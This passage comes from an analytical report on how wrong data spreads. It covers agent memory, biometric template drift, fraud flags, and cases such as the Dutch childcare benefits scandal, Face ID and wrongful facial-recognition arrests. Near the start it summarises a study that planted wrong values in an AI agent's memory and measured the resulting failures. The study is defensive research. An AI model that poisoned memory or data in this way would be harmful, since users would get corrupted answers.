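One remedy is for the agent to keep records of what happened in past tasks but not store rules. For each new task, it works out guidance from similar past tasks, if past results suggest that this helps, and discards the guidance afterwards. Across three language models and three sets of tasks, this method had the highest success rate in seven of nine comparisons. Adding stored rules to the records sometimes sharply reduced success. With Llama-4-Scout on simulated science tasks, the success rate fell from 20%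 to 7%.

The evidence that rules regenerate this way is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that later rules were associated with earlier ones, which is consistent with the idea but does not prove it. Errors can also return under their method, because the records still include actions the agent took under bad guidance.

*MemDoctor* (2026) traced errors more directly, by planting wrong values in an agent's memory during long conversations that included images. The agent's failure rate rose by 43 percentage points, and 80% of the wrong values were still in memory at the end. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence to consult, but only 10 when other records or the original images still supported the right answer.

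## Updating a stored identity without admitting the wrong person

Before a household's voice assistant saves anything to memory, it has to work out who is speaking. If it mistakes one person for another, it files the first person's words under the second person's name. It may also update its record of the second person's voice with a recording of the first, which makes the same mistake more likely next time.

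*Biometric* systems recognise people by their bodies or habits, such as their face, their voice or the rhythm in which they type a password. When a person enrols, a model turns each of one or more samples into a list of numbers, and the system stores the result as the person's *template*. The model later converts a new sample in the same way, and the system accepts the person if the new numbers are close enough to the template.

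A *false acceptance* lets in an impostor, and a *false rejection* turns away the right person. Loosening the threshold causes more false acceptances and fewer false rejections. Researchers often report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

### Why templates go out of date

Faces and voices change with age. *VoxAging* (Ai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) collected online videos of 293 people over as many as 17 years. Among the English speakers, a face-recognition model's equal error rate rose from 0.31% to 1.52% when the samples were ten years apart. For the voice model that did best on a standard test, the rate rose from 2.89% to 3.87%. The increase for that model was 2.6 percentage points for women and 0.6 for men.

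Voices also vary greatly from day to day. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Voiceprints to User Entities*, kept each speaker's first recording as a fixed template and set the threshold so that about 2% of impostors would pass. The system rejected 29.8% of genuine recordings made within a day of the first, and 55.6% of those made about a year later. A newer voice model did much better, but its rejection rate still rose from 5% to 13%. False acceptances fell slightly over the year, so the outdated template mainly caused the system to reject genuine speakers.

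Typing, by contrast, changes with practice. In Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012), *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*, false rejections fell over several sessions even when the templates were not updated, probably because people got used to the password. False acceptances rose because the impostors were practising too.

The safest method is to re-enrol people under supervision, but this takes time and staff. For some face systems, doing this every few years may be enough. *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) found that a typical person's compact 64-bit template changed by only about 1.4 bits per decade. Where changes are faster or supervision is too expensive, the system can update the template itself. *Biometric Template Update under Facial Aging* (2014) reports that continuous updating helped a commercial face-recognition engine cope with ageing.

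### How a template drifts towards an impostor

In *self-update*, the system adds samples that it has accepted to the template, and nobody checks whose they are. Each addition affects the next decision, even if the model that turns faces into numbers doesn't change.

Suppose a template has only two numbers, so each sample is a point on a map. Anna's phone holds four samples whose average, the centre of her template, is (0, 0). It accepts any sample within 5 units of the centre and adds it to the average. Anna's samples scatter around (0, 0), and another person, Ben, has samples that scatter around (4.8, 3.6), 6 units away. Both scatter with a standard deviation of 1 unit in each direction. At first, each attempt by Ben has about a 14% chance of unlocking the phone.

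One of Ben's samples is at (4, 3), exactly 5 units from the centre, and the phone accepts it. The average of the five samples is now (0.8, 0.6), which is 1 unit closer to Ben. The last row of the table covers the case where the phone then also accepts a typical sample of his, at (4.8, 3.6).

| Ben's samples in the template | Centre | Distance to Ben's typical sample | Chance that his next attempt succeeds |
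|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 6 | 14% |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 46% |
| 2 | (1.47, 1.1) | 4.2 | 77% |

Anna would notice nothing, because the phone still accepts almost all of her own samples. Her use of the phone also partly reverses the shift. If she unlocks it five times after Ben's first success, and her samples average (0, 0), the centre moves back to (0.4, 0.3) and Ben's chance of being accepted falls to 28%. The outcome therefore depends on the ratio of impostor samples to genuine ones.

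The usual protection is a second, stricter threshold for updates. Anna's phone might accept samples within 5 units but add only those within 3. Ben would then have roughly a one in 1,100 chance per attempt of altering the original template. The drawback is that when Anna's appearance changes, the stricter threshold excludes most of the samples that would be most useful for updating the template. If new glasses and a different hairstyle moved her samples by 5 units, the phone would still accept 46% of them, but fewer than 2% would update the template.

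A gradual change is easier to follow because each new sample is close to recent ones, but a template can also reach another person in small steps. *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition* (Orrù, Marcialis and Roli, 2019) reports that self-update first adds similar faces of the same person, then gradually drifts to other people when expressions or lighting differ too much from the original conditions. The paper proposes keeping a small, fixed number of the most typical samples per person, which leaves less room for an impostor's samples.

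The averaging method also affects how far an impostor's sample moves the centre. In a plain average of 100 samples, a single impostor sample counts for only 1%, but a real change in the owner registers just as slowly. Some systems instead give the newest sample a fixed weight. If that weight is 10%, an impostor's sample moves the centre a tenth of the way towards it, however long the owner has used the system.

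### A permissive and a strict threshold compared

*A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2013) measured the trade-off with recordings of 51 people typing the same password 50 times in each of eight sessions. The first session supplied the templates. For each of the other seven, the researchers mixed a person's 50 genuine attempts with attempts by other people, so that impostors made between 30% and 80% of the total (200 impostor attempts per session at 80%). The impostors did not try to imitate anyone's typing.

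The system kept two versions of each template and averaged their scores. One version dropped its oldest sample whenever it gained a new one, and the other kept every sample. The permissive update threshold gave equal false acceptance and false rejection rates on the enrolment samples. The strict one allowed only 1% false acceptances on the same samples.

| | Permissive update threshold | Strict update threshold |
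|---|---|---|
| Impostor samples that entered the template | Under 10% and falling over the sessions with up to 50% impostors; rising over the sessions above about 60% | About 0.1%, whatever the share of impostors |
| Genuine samples that the update missed | Up to 26% | More than 84% |
| Equal error rate compared with no updating | Much better with up to 50% impostors, less so beyond that | Slightly better throughout |

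The 0.1% is approximate. Giot and colleagues write that the figure always stayed below 0.1%, but the axis of their chart runs to 0.16%, so some sessions probably exceeded it. Their summary table lists much higher averages for the strict threshold, with 6% of impostor samples absorbed and 55% of genuine ones missed. Those averages are close to what pooling the results for both thresholds would give, so the charts are probably more reliable.

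The percentages understate how much a heavy attack changes the template. If 10% of impostor samples get in, a session with 30% impostors adds about two of them, while a session with 80% impostors adds 20. If the 80% session also added about 40 genuine samples, a third of the new samples would come from the wrong people.

Even so, with 80% impostors the permissive threshold gave better overall accuracy than the strict one. Giot and colleagues think the genuine updates made up for the bad ones. But accuracy worsened from session to session, and seven sessions are too few to tell where it would have ended. Results were broadly similar on their second dataset, which had 100 people and five sessions.

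These results favour a fairly permissive threshold for most personal devices, where the owner makes nearly all the attempts. They support one less strongly for an account that strangers try to access far more often than its owner does.

### Errors that fall on particular people

Raising the update threshold further does not entirely solve the problem. In *Biometric Template Update*, a study of a face verification system, Marcialis, Rattani and Roli (2008) argue that update errors occur at any threshold, and that impostors' samples, once stored, can quickly degrade performance.

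An average error rate also doesn't show whose templates go wrong. Marcialis and Roli (2009), in *An experimental analysis of the relationship between biometric template update*, grouped people by "Doddington's zoo", which classifies them by how easily a system recognises them and how easily others pass for them. They found strong evidence that self-update affected the groups differently, and suggested adapting the update procedure to the person.

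In the map example, if Ben's typical sample were 8 units from Anna's centre instead of 6, his initial chance of unlocking her phone would be about 0.1% instead of 14%. A threshold that is quite safe for one person can therefore be poor for someone with a lookalike. As well as checking the average error rate, an operator should count the templates that have moved a long way.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) demonstrated in *Poisoning adaptive biometric systems* that an attacker can also deliberately corrupt templates through the system's updates.

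### Voice assistants with several users

The two-threshold design has reappeared in recent work on assistants that keep a separate memory for each speaker. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 30 sets of conversations, each between two synthetic voices. Their system linked a recording to the closest stored voice if the similarity was at least 0.489, and otherwise created a new profile. They asked it 4,113 spoken questions whose answers depended on who was asking, such as "What did I research?"

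When the system updated a voice template after every match, it opened the wrong person's memory for 115 questions. An update threshold of 0.54 reduced this to 32, and 0.58 reduced it to none. In Zhang and colleagues' routing figures, the system mistook two of the 60 speakers for someone else the first time they spoke, with or without the stricter threshold. Those mistakes seem to have done lasting damage only when they changed the template.

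With fixed templates, the system also opened no wrong memories on clean recordings, but it split the 60 speakers into 193 profiles, compared with 113 with the stricter update threshold. The difference mattered more under simulated changes of room and microphone, where the system opened the right memory and answered correctly for 71.8% of questions with the stricter threshold and 60.2% with fixed templates.

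The strict threshold did much less harm here than in the typing study. One likely reason is that a synthetic voice stays more consistent than a person does. Zhang and colleagues also used the same voice model to check the synthetic recordings and to recognise them, which may have made the clean test easier. They did not test the stricter threshold on real recordings. Updating a running average after every match grouped the real recordings better overall, but the share of matches that went to the correct person fell from 66% to 47%.

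The protection also depends on how the system processes recordings before the comparison. In another version of the assistant, separate software first grouped the recordings in each session by speaker. This version opened the wrong memory for 272 questions on clean recordings, even with the stricter update threshold. If the software puts two people in one group, the sample mixes their voices, and a threshold cannot separate them.

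*Beyond Dyadic Memory* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also updates a stored voice only above a stricter threshold, using a fixed weight for the newest sample. *PERSIST* (2026) describes a spoken-dialogue system that updates the stored voice after every match and gives longer recordings more weight. Zhang and colleagues' evidence suggests that this design is riskier, though a different voice model could have different error rates.

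### Using a second biometric or the original template

Both thresholds rely on the same measurement, so a sample misleading enough to pass the first may also pass the second. A different biometric can provide separate evidence. In *co-update*, a confident fingerprint match, for example, lets the system add a face sample that matched too weakly to be added on its own. In *Analysis of unsupervised template update in biometric recognition systems*, Didaci, Marcialis and Roli (2014) found that co-update outperformed self-update. They used a simulation model that they checked against a dataset built for comparing such methods.

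Co-update helps with changes that a strict threshold misses, such as a new beard. But one false fingerprint match can add another person's face. A more cautious system could require both biometrics to match. If each wrongly accepted 1% of impostors and their errors were independent, only one impostor in 10,000 would pass both. But this system would have trouble with the new beard again, because the face would have to match before the update.

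Another option is to keep the original template unchanged alongside the updated one. In the map example, suppose the phone also required every sample to be within 5 units of the original centre. Ben's chance of being accepted could then never exceed 14%, however far the updated centre moved. However, Anna would be locked out more often as she changed, and would eventually have to enrol again.

The protection disappears if a match with either template is enough. In their 2012 study, Giot and colleagues compared nine arrangements on typing data, with impostors making 30% of the attempts. One arrangement compared each attempt with both the original template and an updated one that kept every added sample, then used the closer match. It absorbed more impostor samples than any other arrangement and was one of the two worst overall. Averaging the scores from an original and an updated template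 gave middling results. The best arrangement updated both of its templates in different ways and kept no original. An original template is therefore useful for limiting drift, but these experiments give little reason to expect that simply adding it to the comparison will improve accuracy.

### How Face ID uses the passcode

The most familiar system of this kind is Face ID, which unlocks Apple's phones and tablets. In 2017, Apple described how Face ID updates itself, though Orrù and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no face-verification product with a self-update algorithm.

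Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways the stored face data can change. In one, Face ID may keep the new face data from a successful match if its quality is good enough, use it for a limited number of further matches, and then discard it. Because this self-update is temporary, a bad sample does not stay permanently.

Face ID can also learn from a face it has just rejected, which ordinary self-update never does. If the face was fairly close and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone captures the face again and adds it to the stored data. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives shaving off a full beard as an example. Face ID discards this addition too after a limited number of matches, or when the user stops matching it.

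The passcode is a useful check because it is independent of the face, but it proves only that the person knows the passcode. In 2017, two brothers posted a video of both of them unlocking the same iPhone X. iMore's *No, siblings aren't 'fooling' Face ID — they're training it* explains that the phone had correctly rejected the second brother, who then entered the passcode several times. Each time, he in effect confirmed that his face belonged to the owner.

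iMore argues that this is not a security failure, since anyone with the passcode already has more access than Face ID gives, including the ability to reset it. That is true while the relative knows the passcode. But an owner who lends it once may expect to end the access by changing it, and a new passcode is not among the events that Apple lists as removing the added face data. The option to reset Face ID is. Someone who has shared a passcode with a close relative and wants to end the arrangement should therefore change the passcode, reset Face ID and enrol again.

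A relative may be able to unlock a phone without the passcode. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone at less than one in a million, but warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Inquirer Technology's *iPhone X unlocked by woman’s 10-year-old son using Face ID* reports that in 2017 a phone unlocked immediately for its owner's son. After his mother enrolled her face again, he could no longer unlock it. When she enrolled once more, indoors under night-time lighting as she had originally, he unlocked it on his third try.

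This family's experience suggests that the quality of the first template matters as much as the rules for updating it, though one case cannot show how common the problem is. A passcode check before large updates would not have helped, because there was no failed match to trigger it.

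## Tracing one wrong flag through access, monitoring and scoring

A false match on a phone lets the wrong person into one device. It can do much more damage when an organisation stores the match as a *flag*, a mark on a person's record such as "identity mismatch" or "high risk". Staff and software then use the flag in other decisions, without access to the original match or any way to judge how reliable it was.

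### A false match at a payment app

Suppose Dana opens an account with a payment app. The app compares her photo with photos from past fraud cases, and she happens to look like a woman who opened accounts with forged papers. The similarity score is 0.81 and the threshold is 0.80, so the app stores "fraud match: yes" on her record.

Because of the flag, the app refuses her instant transfers, and staff check her account every month. During one check, they notice she has moved without updating her address. Her risk score rises above the app's limit. An analyst closes the account and files the case as "confirmed fraud", and the next version of the risk model trains on it.

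| Step | New evidence about Dana | What came only from the earlier flag |
|---|---|---|
| Match at enrolment | A resemblance just above the threshold | Nothing |
| Access refused | None | The refusal |
| Account monitored | None | The decision to look every month |
| Irregularity found | An out-of-date address | The many extra chances of finding it |
| Risk score raised | None beyond the address | The match and the refusals, which the model reads as separate warnings |
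| Case stored as "confirmed fraud" | None | The label |
| Model retrained | None | A false example for the model to learn from |

Most of these entries are accurate, and only the label is false. The faces did look alike, the app did refuse the transfers, and the address was out of date.

Until the model is retrained, each error in Dana's case leads to the next, and the errors harm her. Retraining feeds the mistake back into the model and extends it to other customers. Her row in the training data links a recent move and several refused transfers with fraud, so customers with similar records may get higher scores even if they don't look like anyone in the fraud file. One row changes the model little, but any false match can produce a similar row through the same procedure.

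### Three checks that repeat one mistake

The app's managers close an account only when the face match, a warning from a partner bank and the analyst's review all agree, so they might feel safe. If each check wrongly flags 5% of honest customers and their errors are independent, all three flag 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of honest customers, or one in 8,000.

Now suppose the bank and the analyst can both see the face match, and each follows it 80% of the time. All three then fail together in 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2% of cases, 256 times as often as if their errors were independent. The face match alone is wrong for 5% of honest customers, so the two extra checks remove only about a third of its errors.

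Auditing each check separately may not reveal the problem. If the bank flags 80% of the honest customers whom the app has already flagged and about 1% of the others, its overall false positive rate is still 5%.

Repetition also inflates risk scores. Suppose 1% of new customers are fraudsters, so the odds that Dana is one are 1 to 99. If a face match is ten times as likely for a fraudster as for an honest customer, it multiplies the odds by ten, giving 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%.

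But the match appears three times in Dana's record: in its own field, in the partner bank's warning it prompted, and in the refused transfers it caused. A scoring rule that treats these as three independent pieces of evidence multiplies the odds by ten three times, raising them to 1,000 to 99, a probability of 91%, although nobody has learned anything new about her.

Unlike a rule that adds a fixed number of points for each warning, a model trained on reliable outcomes can learn that the three fields usually rise and fall together, and give them less weight.

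### What monthly checks find

Few records are perfect, so suppose each check of an honest customer's account has a 2% chance of finding an irregularity. The chance that 24 monthly checks all find nothing is 0.98^24, or about 62%. Dana therefore has about a 38% chance of having an irregularity on file after two years, compared with 2% for an honest customer whom staff check once.

The app's estimate of the probability that Dana is committing fraud depends on which of these figures it uses. Suppose 24 checks would find something on 60% of fraudsters. If the app compares that with the 38% for honest customers under the same monitoring, the finding multiplies the odds of fraud by only about 1.6 and raises the probability from 9% to 14%. If the app uses the 2% for ordinary customers instead, the finding multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability to 75%.

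The app could avoid this error by recording how many times staff checked on a person, as well as what they found. Findings could then be divided by checks, just as recorded crimes can be divided by patrols.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Dana's case is invented, but Dutch government documents describe most of its steps. From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office used a risk classification model on claims for childcare and rent benefits. Each month the model scored claims from 0 to 1, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones. The government published details after Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) drew attention to the model.

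*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter sent to parliament on 26 November, describes the retraining loop. The original training examples came mostly from claims that staff had already reviewed by hand, and the office later added claims that the model had selected.

A second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 8 December, describes how flags entered the same loop. Fraud staff put some people on a watchlist, and for a long time afterwards every claim or change those people made went to manual review. The office then trained the model on the reviewers' conclusions. The ministry could not explain why some people in the fraud register went on the watchlist and others did not.

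Those conclusions were unreliable labels. Until October 2019, the office applied the rules so strictly that a missing document, or a small shortfall in the parent's own contribution, could make a whole claim "incorrect". The ministry also acknowledges that parents wrongly lost benefits when the office failed to record their documents properly. A model trained on such cases would have learned partly to predict missing paperwork.

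The official figures are in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. Between 2014 and 2019, the model selected childcare claims for review 26,054 times. Staff stopped the benefit in 39% of these cases, lowered it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. In about two thirds of the stopped cases, staff had asked for documents but never sent a reminder.

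In about 12% of the selected childcare cases, the parent later received a label of intent or gross negligence. The ministry admits that staff often gave this label without enough evidence, or because the debt exceeded a certain amount. So a strict reading of the rules could create a large debt, the debt could count as a sign of intent, and the label could then disqualify the parent from a personal payment plan. The model also used existing benefit debts as an indicator, so a wrongful demand for repayment could have raised a parent's next score. This last link is an inference, and the published figures do not show how often it happened.

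The documents also do not establish that the model got worse with each retraining, and some evidence suggests otherwise. The model used an indicator for whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found discriminatory in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The indicator's influence shrank as the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality, and the office dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018.

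It may have helped that reviewers did not know a claim's score or why the model had selected it, and that the office also reviewed some randomly selected claims over the years. The ministry still concluded that it could not rule out bias in the model. The data protection authority found no records of training before March 2016, so nobody can fully reconstruct what the model learned.

The benefits office later compared 600 childcare cases that the model had selected with 600 that staff reviewed because the benefit was large. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) found no sign that staff treated the model's cases more harshly. Staff telephoned the people selected by the model somewhat more often, and fewer of those people entered the fraud register within a year. This is good evidence against the idea that a high score alone made reviewers harsher.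 But both groups had been singled out as high-risk, so the comparison is of little use for judging how either group fared relative to parents whom nobody selected.

The clearest difference was in how often staff added a flag called "treat differently", which sent every later claim or change to manual review. They added it in 233 of the model's 600 cases and 186 of the others, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But they asked for new documents in only seven of the 233 cases. The office has since deleted all such flags more than a year old.

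The same study provides limited evidence about the quality of the labels. People challenged the decision in 67 of the model's 600 childcare cases and succeeded in 46. Those with strong grounds were probably more likely to object, so the success rate of about two thirds can't be taken as the error rate for all the decisions. It is unclear whether the office corrected the training examples after a successful objection.

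### How a fraud register lost its context

The Dutch tax administration, which then included the benefits office, kept its fraud register in a system called FSV. The register covered about 270,000 people when the administration switched FSV off in February 2020, according to *Eindverslag MM1 & MM2* (2023). It held anonymous tips, police findings and, until early 2018, tax returns that selection models had picked out. Some entries concerned victims of fraud, and some of the attached court judgments were acquittals.

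An investigation by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that such different entries came to look alike because staff ticked a box marked "fraud" before anyone had established fraud. In one department, staff ticked it by default when adding returns in bulk, because about 80% of the returns they reviewed needed correcting. One employee conceded to the investigators that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraud, but said staff had assumed nothing would happen with the tick.

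The reasons for some entries were also lost. About 100,000 entries came from older systems, and nobody recorded their origin in a traceable way during the transfer. When tax staff investigated a suspicion and found no fraud, they generally did not add the result to the register, whereas benefits staff did record outcomes there.

Old entries stayed because the system had no function for erasing them. "Deleting" an entry only moved it where ordinary users could not see it. When the administration removed all entries from before 2014, the register shrank by 52%.

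Some users could see only whether a person was in the register, not why. To them, a police finding looked the same as a tip about a neighbour's expensive car. One official told the investigators that staff disbelieved nine out of ten tips of that kind. Suppose a register holds 100 tips, of which 10 are right, and 100 police findings, of which 90 are right. For someone who sees only that a person is listed, the best estimate of the chance of fraud is 50% for everyone. That is five times the true rate for people named in tips, and much too low for people named in police findings.

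An entry could lead to closer monitoring, and in some cases the administration automatically refused a payment plan because a person was listed. The data protection authority fined the administration €3.7 million. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* attributes €750,000 of this to incorrect and obsolete information and €250,000 to keeping data too long.

Most of this damage spread from one step to the next. The register was not automatically connected to the benefits model, although the developers used checked and corrected cases from the register's predecessor to train the model's first version in 2013. Afterwards, some of the register's suspicions entered retraining through the watchlist, which led to people being reviewed.

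### A name on a credit report

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in the United States. The dealer ran a credit check, and the salesman refused to sell to him, saying he was on "a terrorist list". The credit report carried the message "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE", according to the appeal court's account in TransUnion's *Petitioners appendix* (2020). OFAC is the American office that lists people businesses may not deal with, including suspected terrorists and drug traffickers.

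The alert was for a matching name, but the salesman explained it as a match to the person. According to Midpage's case summary of *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2014), the credit agency TransUnion compared only first and last names and added alerts automatically, without further verification.

A name is a poor identifier to share between systems because many people can have the same one. Suppose 1,000 people share a name and one of them is on the list. Matching by name alone would wrongly flag the other 999. If their birthdays are spread evenly over 70 years, also matching by date of birth would leave about a 4% chance of wrongly flagging any of them. The drawback of a more precise identifier is that if someone attaches a false record to a person's national identity number, every system that uses the number will retrieve it.

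Ramirez also had trouble seeing the error. According to Midpage's *Sergio Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), when people asked for their files, TransUnion sent them a copy without the alert. It described the possible match in a separate letter that didn't clearly explain how to dispute it.

The resulting class action covered 8,185 people with such alerts. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to third parties during the period in question. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only those 1,853 had suffered the concrete harm needed to sue for damages over the alerts, and that a risk of future harm was not enough, according to the Federalist Society's case summary. The decision overturned a $60 million jury verdict. The parties later reached a settlement, which received final approval, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ramirez case reaches final approval of class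 settlement* (2023).

The other 6,332 people also matter to someone building a system. Their flags had not reached a lender in that period, but their next credit application could have sent the flag to one. There is no sign of a retraining loop in this case. The matching software compared names with a list, and the error spread because other businesses read the result.

### Arrests after a face match

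Police in the United States have arrested people after facial recognition software matched them to somebody else's crime. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen such arrests in recent years. This count covers only known cases, and an error rate can't be calculated because nobody publishes how many searches police run or how many of the resulting arrests are mistaken.

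In one of them, Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in Kentucky after a 2024 arrest for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to proceed. The judge held that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI conclusion.

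In the ruling, the judge also saw "good reason" to think the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. According to the complaint, the police department's policy treated a face match only as a lead. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the disputed facts.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. She spent six months in custody over bank thefts in a state far from her home. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (2026) reports that her complaint alleges the police treated a facial recognition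 match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating evidence. Her time in custody is documented, but the account of the detective's reasoning is still an allegation.

A face match from a large database is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 10 million photographs will return about ten innocent people. A detective who then compares the photographs and sees a strong resemblance has learned little, because the software chose those people for their resemblance. The same is true of a bank clerk who picks the suspect from a photo line-up. Evidence of where the person was, or whose phone was at the scene, doesn't depend on the face and can expose the mistake, as it did for Osorio.

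None of the reports on these arrests describes a model that retrained on the result, so the cases are chains rather than loops. An arrest could still make later mistakes more likely without retraining. If police add the arrest photograph to the database they search, a wrongly arrested person can come up in every future search, even after prosecutors drop the charges.

### Watchlists shared between shops

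Some shops photograph suspected thieves and use facial recognition to alert staff when those people return. Sharing the photos between branches increases the number of comparisons, and therefore the number of false alerts.

Suppose a shop has 50 faces on its list and 1,000 visitors a day, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The shop makes 50,000 comparisons a day and gets one false alert about every 20 days. If 200 branches pool their lists, each shop searches 10,000 faces and gets about ten false alerts a day. Most of the added faces belong to people who live near other branches and may never visit this one, so they bring many more chances of a false alert than of a correct one.

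In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of carelessly running a facial recognition system of this kind in hundreds of stores. According to its complaint, one stored photograph set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days, from New York to Los Angeles. One person could not have made all those visits. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

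A central log should make a pattern like that easy to catch, because it would show the same person in two distant cities at once, but each store's staff saw only their own alert. The complaint was about false matches and how staff treated customers, not about a model that retrained on those matches. The errors would feed back into the system if a store saved the photograph from a false alert as a new picture of the thief, much as a phone adds an impostor's face to a template.

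### When sharing a flag helps

Shared flags exist because fraudsters also move from one organisation to another. The Dutch benefits office stepped up its controls after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The office later treated login details or citizen numbers that reappeared from earlier fraud cases as a lead worth investigating. An office that could not see the earlier cases would have to discover the fraud again. The Dutch office combined this lead with counts of claims by nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality discriminatory, but a reused number is informative without the counts.

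Sharing flags increases both the benefit of correct ones and the harm of wrong ones. Suppose a fraudster would take $1,000 from each of ten lenders. If the first lender to notice warns the others, the loss falls from $10,000 to $1,000. If the flag is wrong, an honest applicant loses access to ten lenders instead of one. The tenth refusal may hurt more than the first, because the applicant has nowhere left to apply. The case for sharing therefore depends heavily on how many of the flags are right, which a lender cannot judge from a bare "yes".

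A shared record can also save people from proving the same thing twice. The Dutch study of manual reviews included 600 rent-benefit cases that staff had flagged for review after an earlier check. Staff asked for documents in 12 of them, compared with 423 of the 600 rent cases that the model selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* attributes this to the earlier check being recent, so staff often still had the papers. However, 345 of the flagged cases went through more than one review for the same benefit year, compared with 37 of the model's cases.

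## Checking a flag before acting on it and correcting it afterwards

The usual safeguard against a wrong flag is for a staff member to check it before anyone acts on it. How well this works depends on how many flags there are and whether reviewers judge each flag themselves or defer to the system.

### How many flags a reviewer faces

Suppose an organisation screens 100,000 people, and 100 of them (0.1%) are true cases. Its system detects 95% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It produces 95 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the 1,094 flags are correct.

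At 15 minutes each, checking all the flags would take one person about 274 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The table compares a careful reviewer, who catches 90% of the false flags, with one who usually defers to the system and catches 20%.

| Review | Staff hours | False flags left | Share of remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 999 | 9% |
| One reviewer who defers | 274 | 799 | 11% |
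| One careful reviewer | 274 | 100 | 49% |
| Two careful reviewers, working separately | 322 | 10 | 90% |

In the last row, the second reviewer checks only the 195 flags that the first upheld, which adds 49 hours. The gain depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes. If the second always agreed with the first, 100 false flags would remain.

The table optimistically assumes that reviewers never dismiss a correct flag. Reviewers who see ten false flags for every correct one would be right 91% of the time if they dismissed every flag, and they may start dismissing flags out of habit.

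Raising the threshold may be cheaper than hiring more reviewers. If a stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.2% and the detection rate to 85%, reviewers would have 285 flags to check, which would take 71 hours, but the system would miss ten more true cases.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. The program made some fraud findings alone and referred other cases to an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the state's later review of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

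| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A higher figure of 93% often appears in accounts of the scandal. It comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 findings that the program had made alone (Associated Press, 2017), so it does not apply to the whole system.

Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often as those that did not, but this is not a controlled test of human review because the two groups contained different cases. Investigators may have received cases with stronger or weaker evidence. They had also been in contact with the claimants, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Some of the benefit may therefore have come from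 hearing the claimant's side.

In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they had no right to but had not intended fraud. "Fraud" would still be the wrong label for them when training a model to predict fraud.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, helps explain why staff involvement did not prevent more errors. By then the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that had involved staff. In 72% of these, the finding came from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter.

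Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Averaging spreads this over all 13 weeks at $500 a week, so she seems to have been working while she claimed benefits. An investigator who accepted the averaging would wrongly confirm fraud, however carefully they checked the arithmetic.

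The agency could expose the mistake by asking the employer for wages week by week. Employers often failed to supply them and the agency reversed the finding anyway, so some of those claimants may really have worked while claiming. In another 15% of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and got new information. Better evidence seems to have mattered at least as much as closer attention.

Michigan stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, and a later state law required a person to verify each one. Human review can fail when there are too many cases. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that in December 2022 state auditors found about 800,000 open fraud investigations, with no payment made in nearly 80% of them. At 15 minutes each, clearing them would take 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 people. If the agency withholds money until the review, a wrong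 flag harms the claimant before anyone reviews it.

### Evidence that reviewers defer

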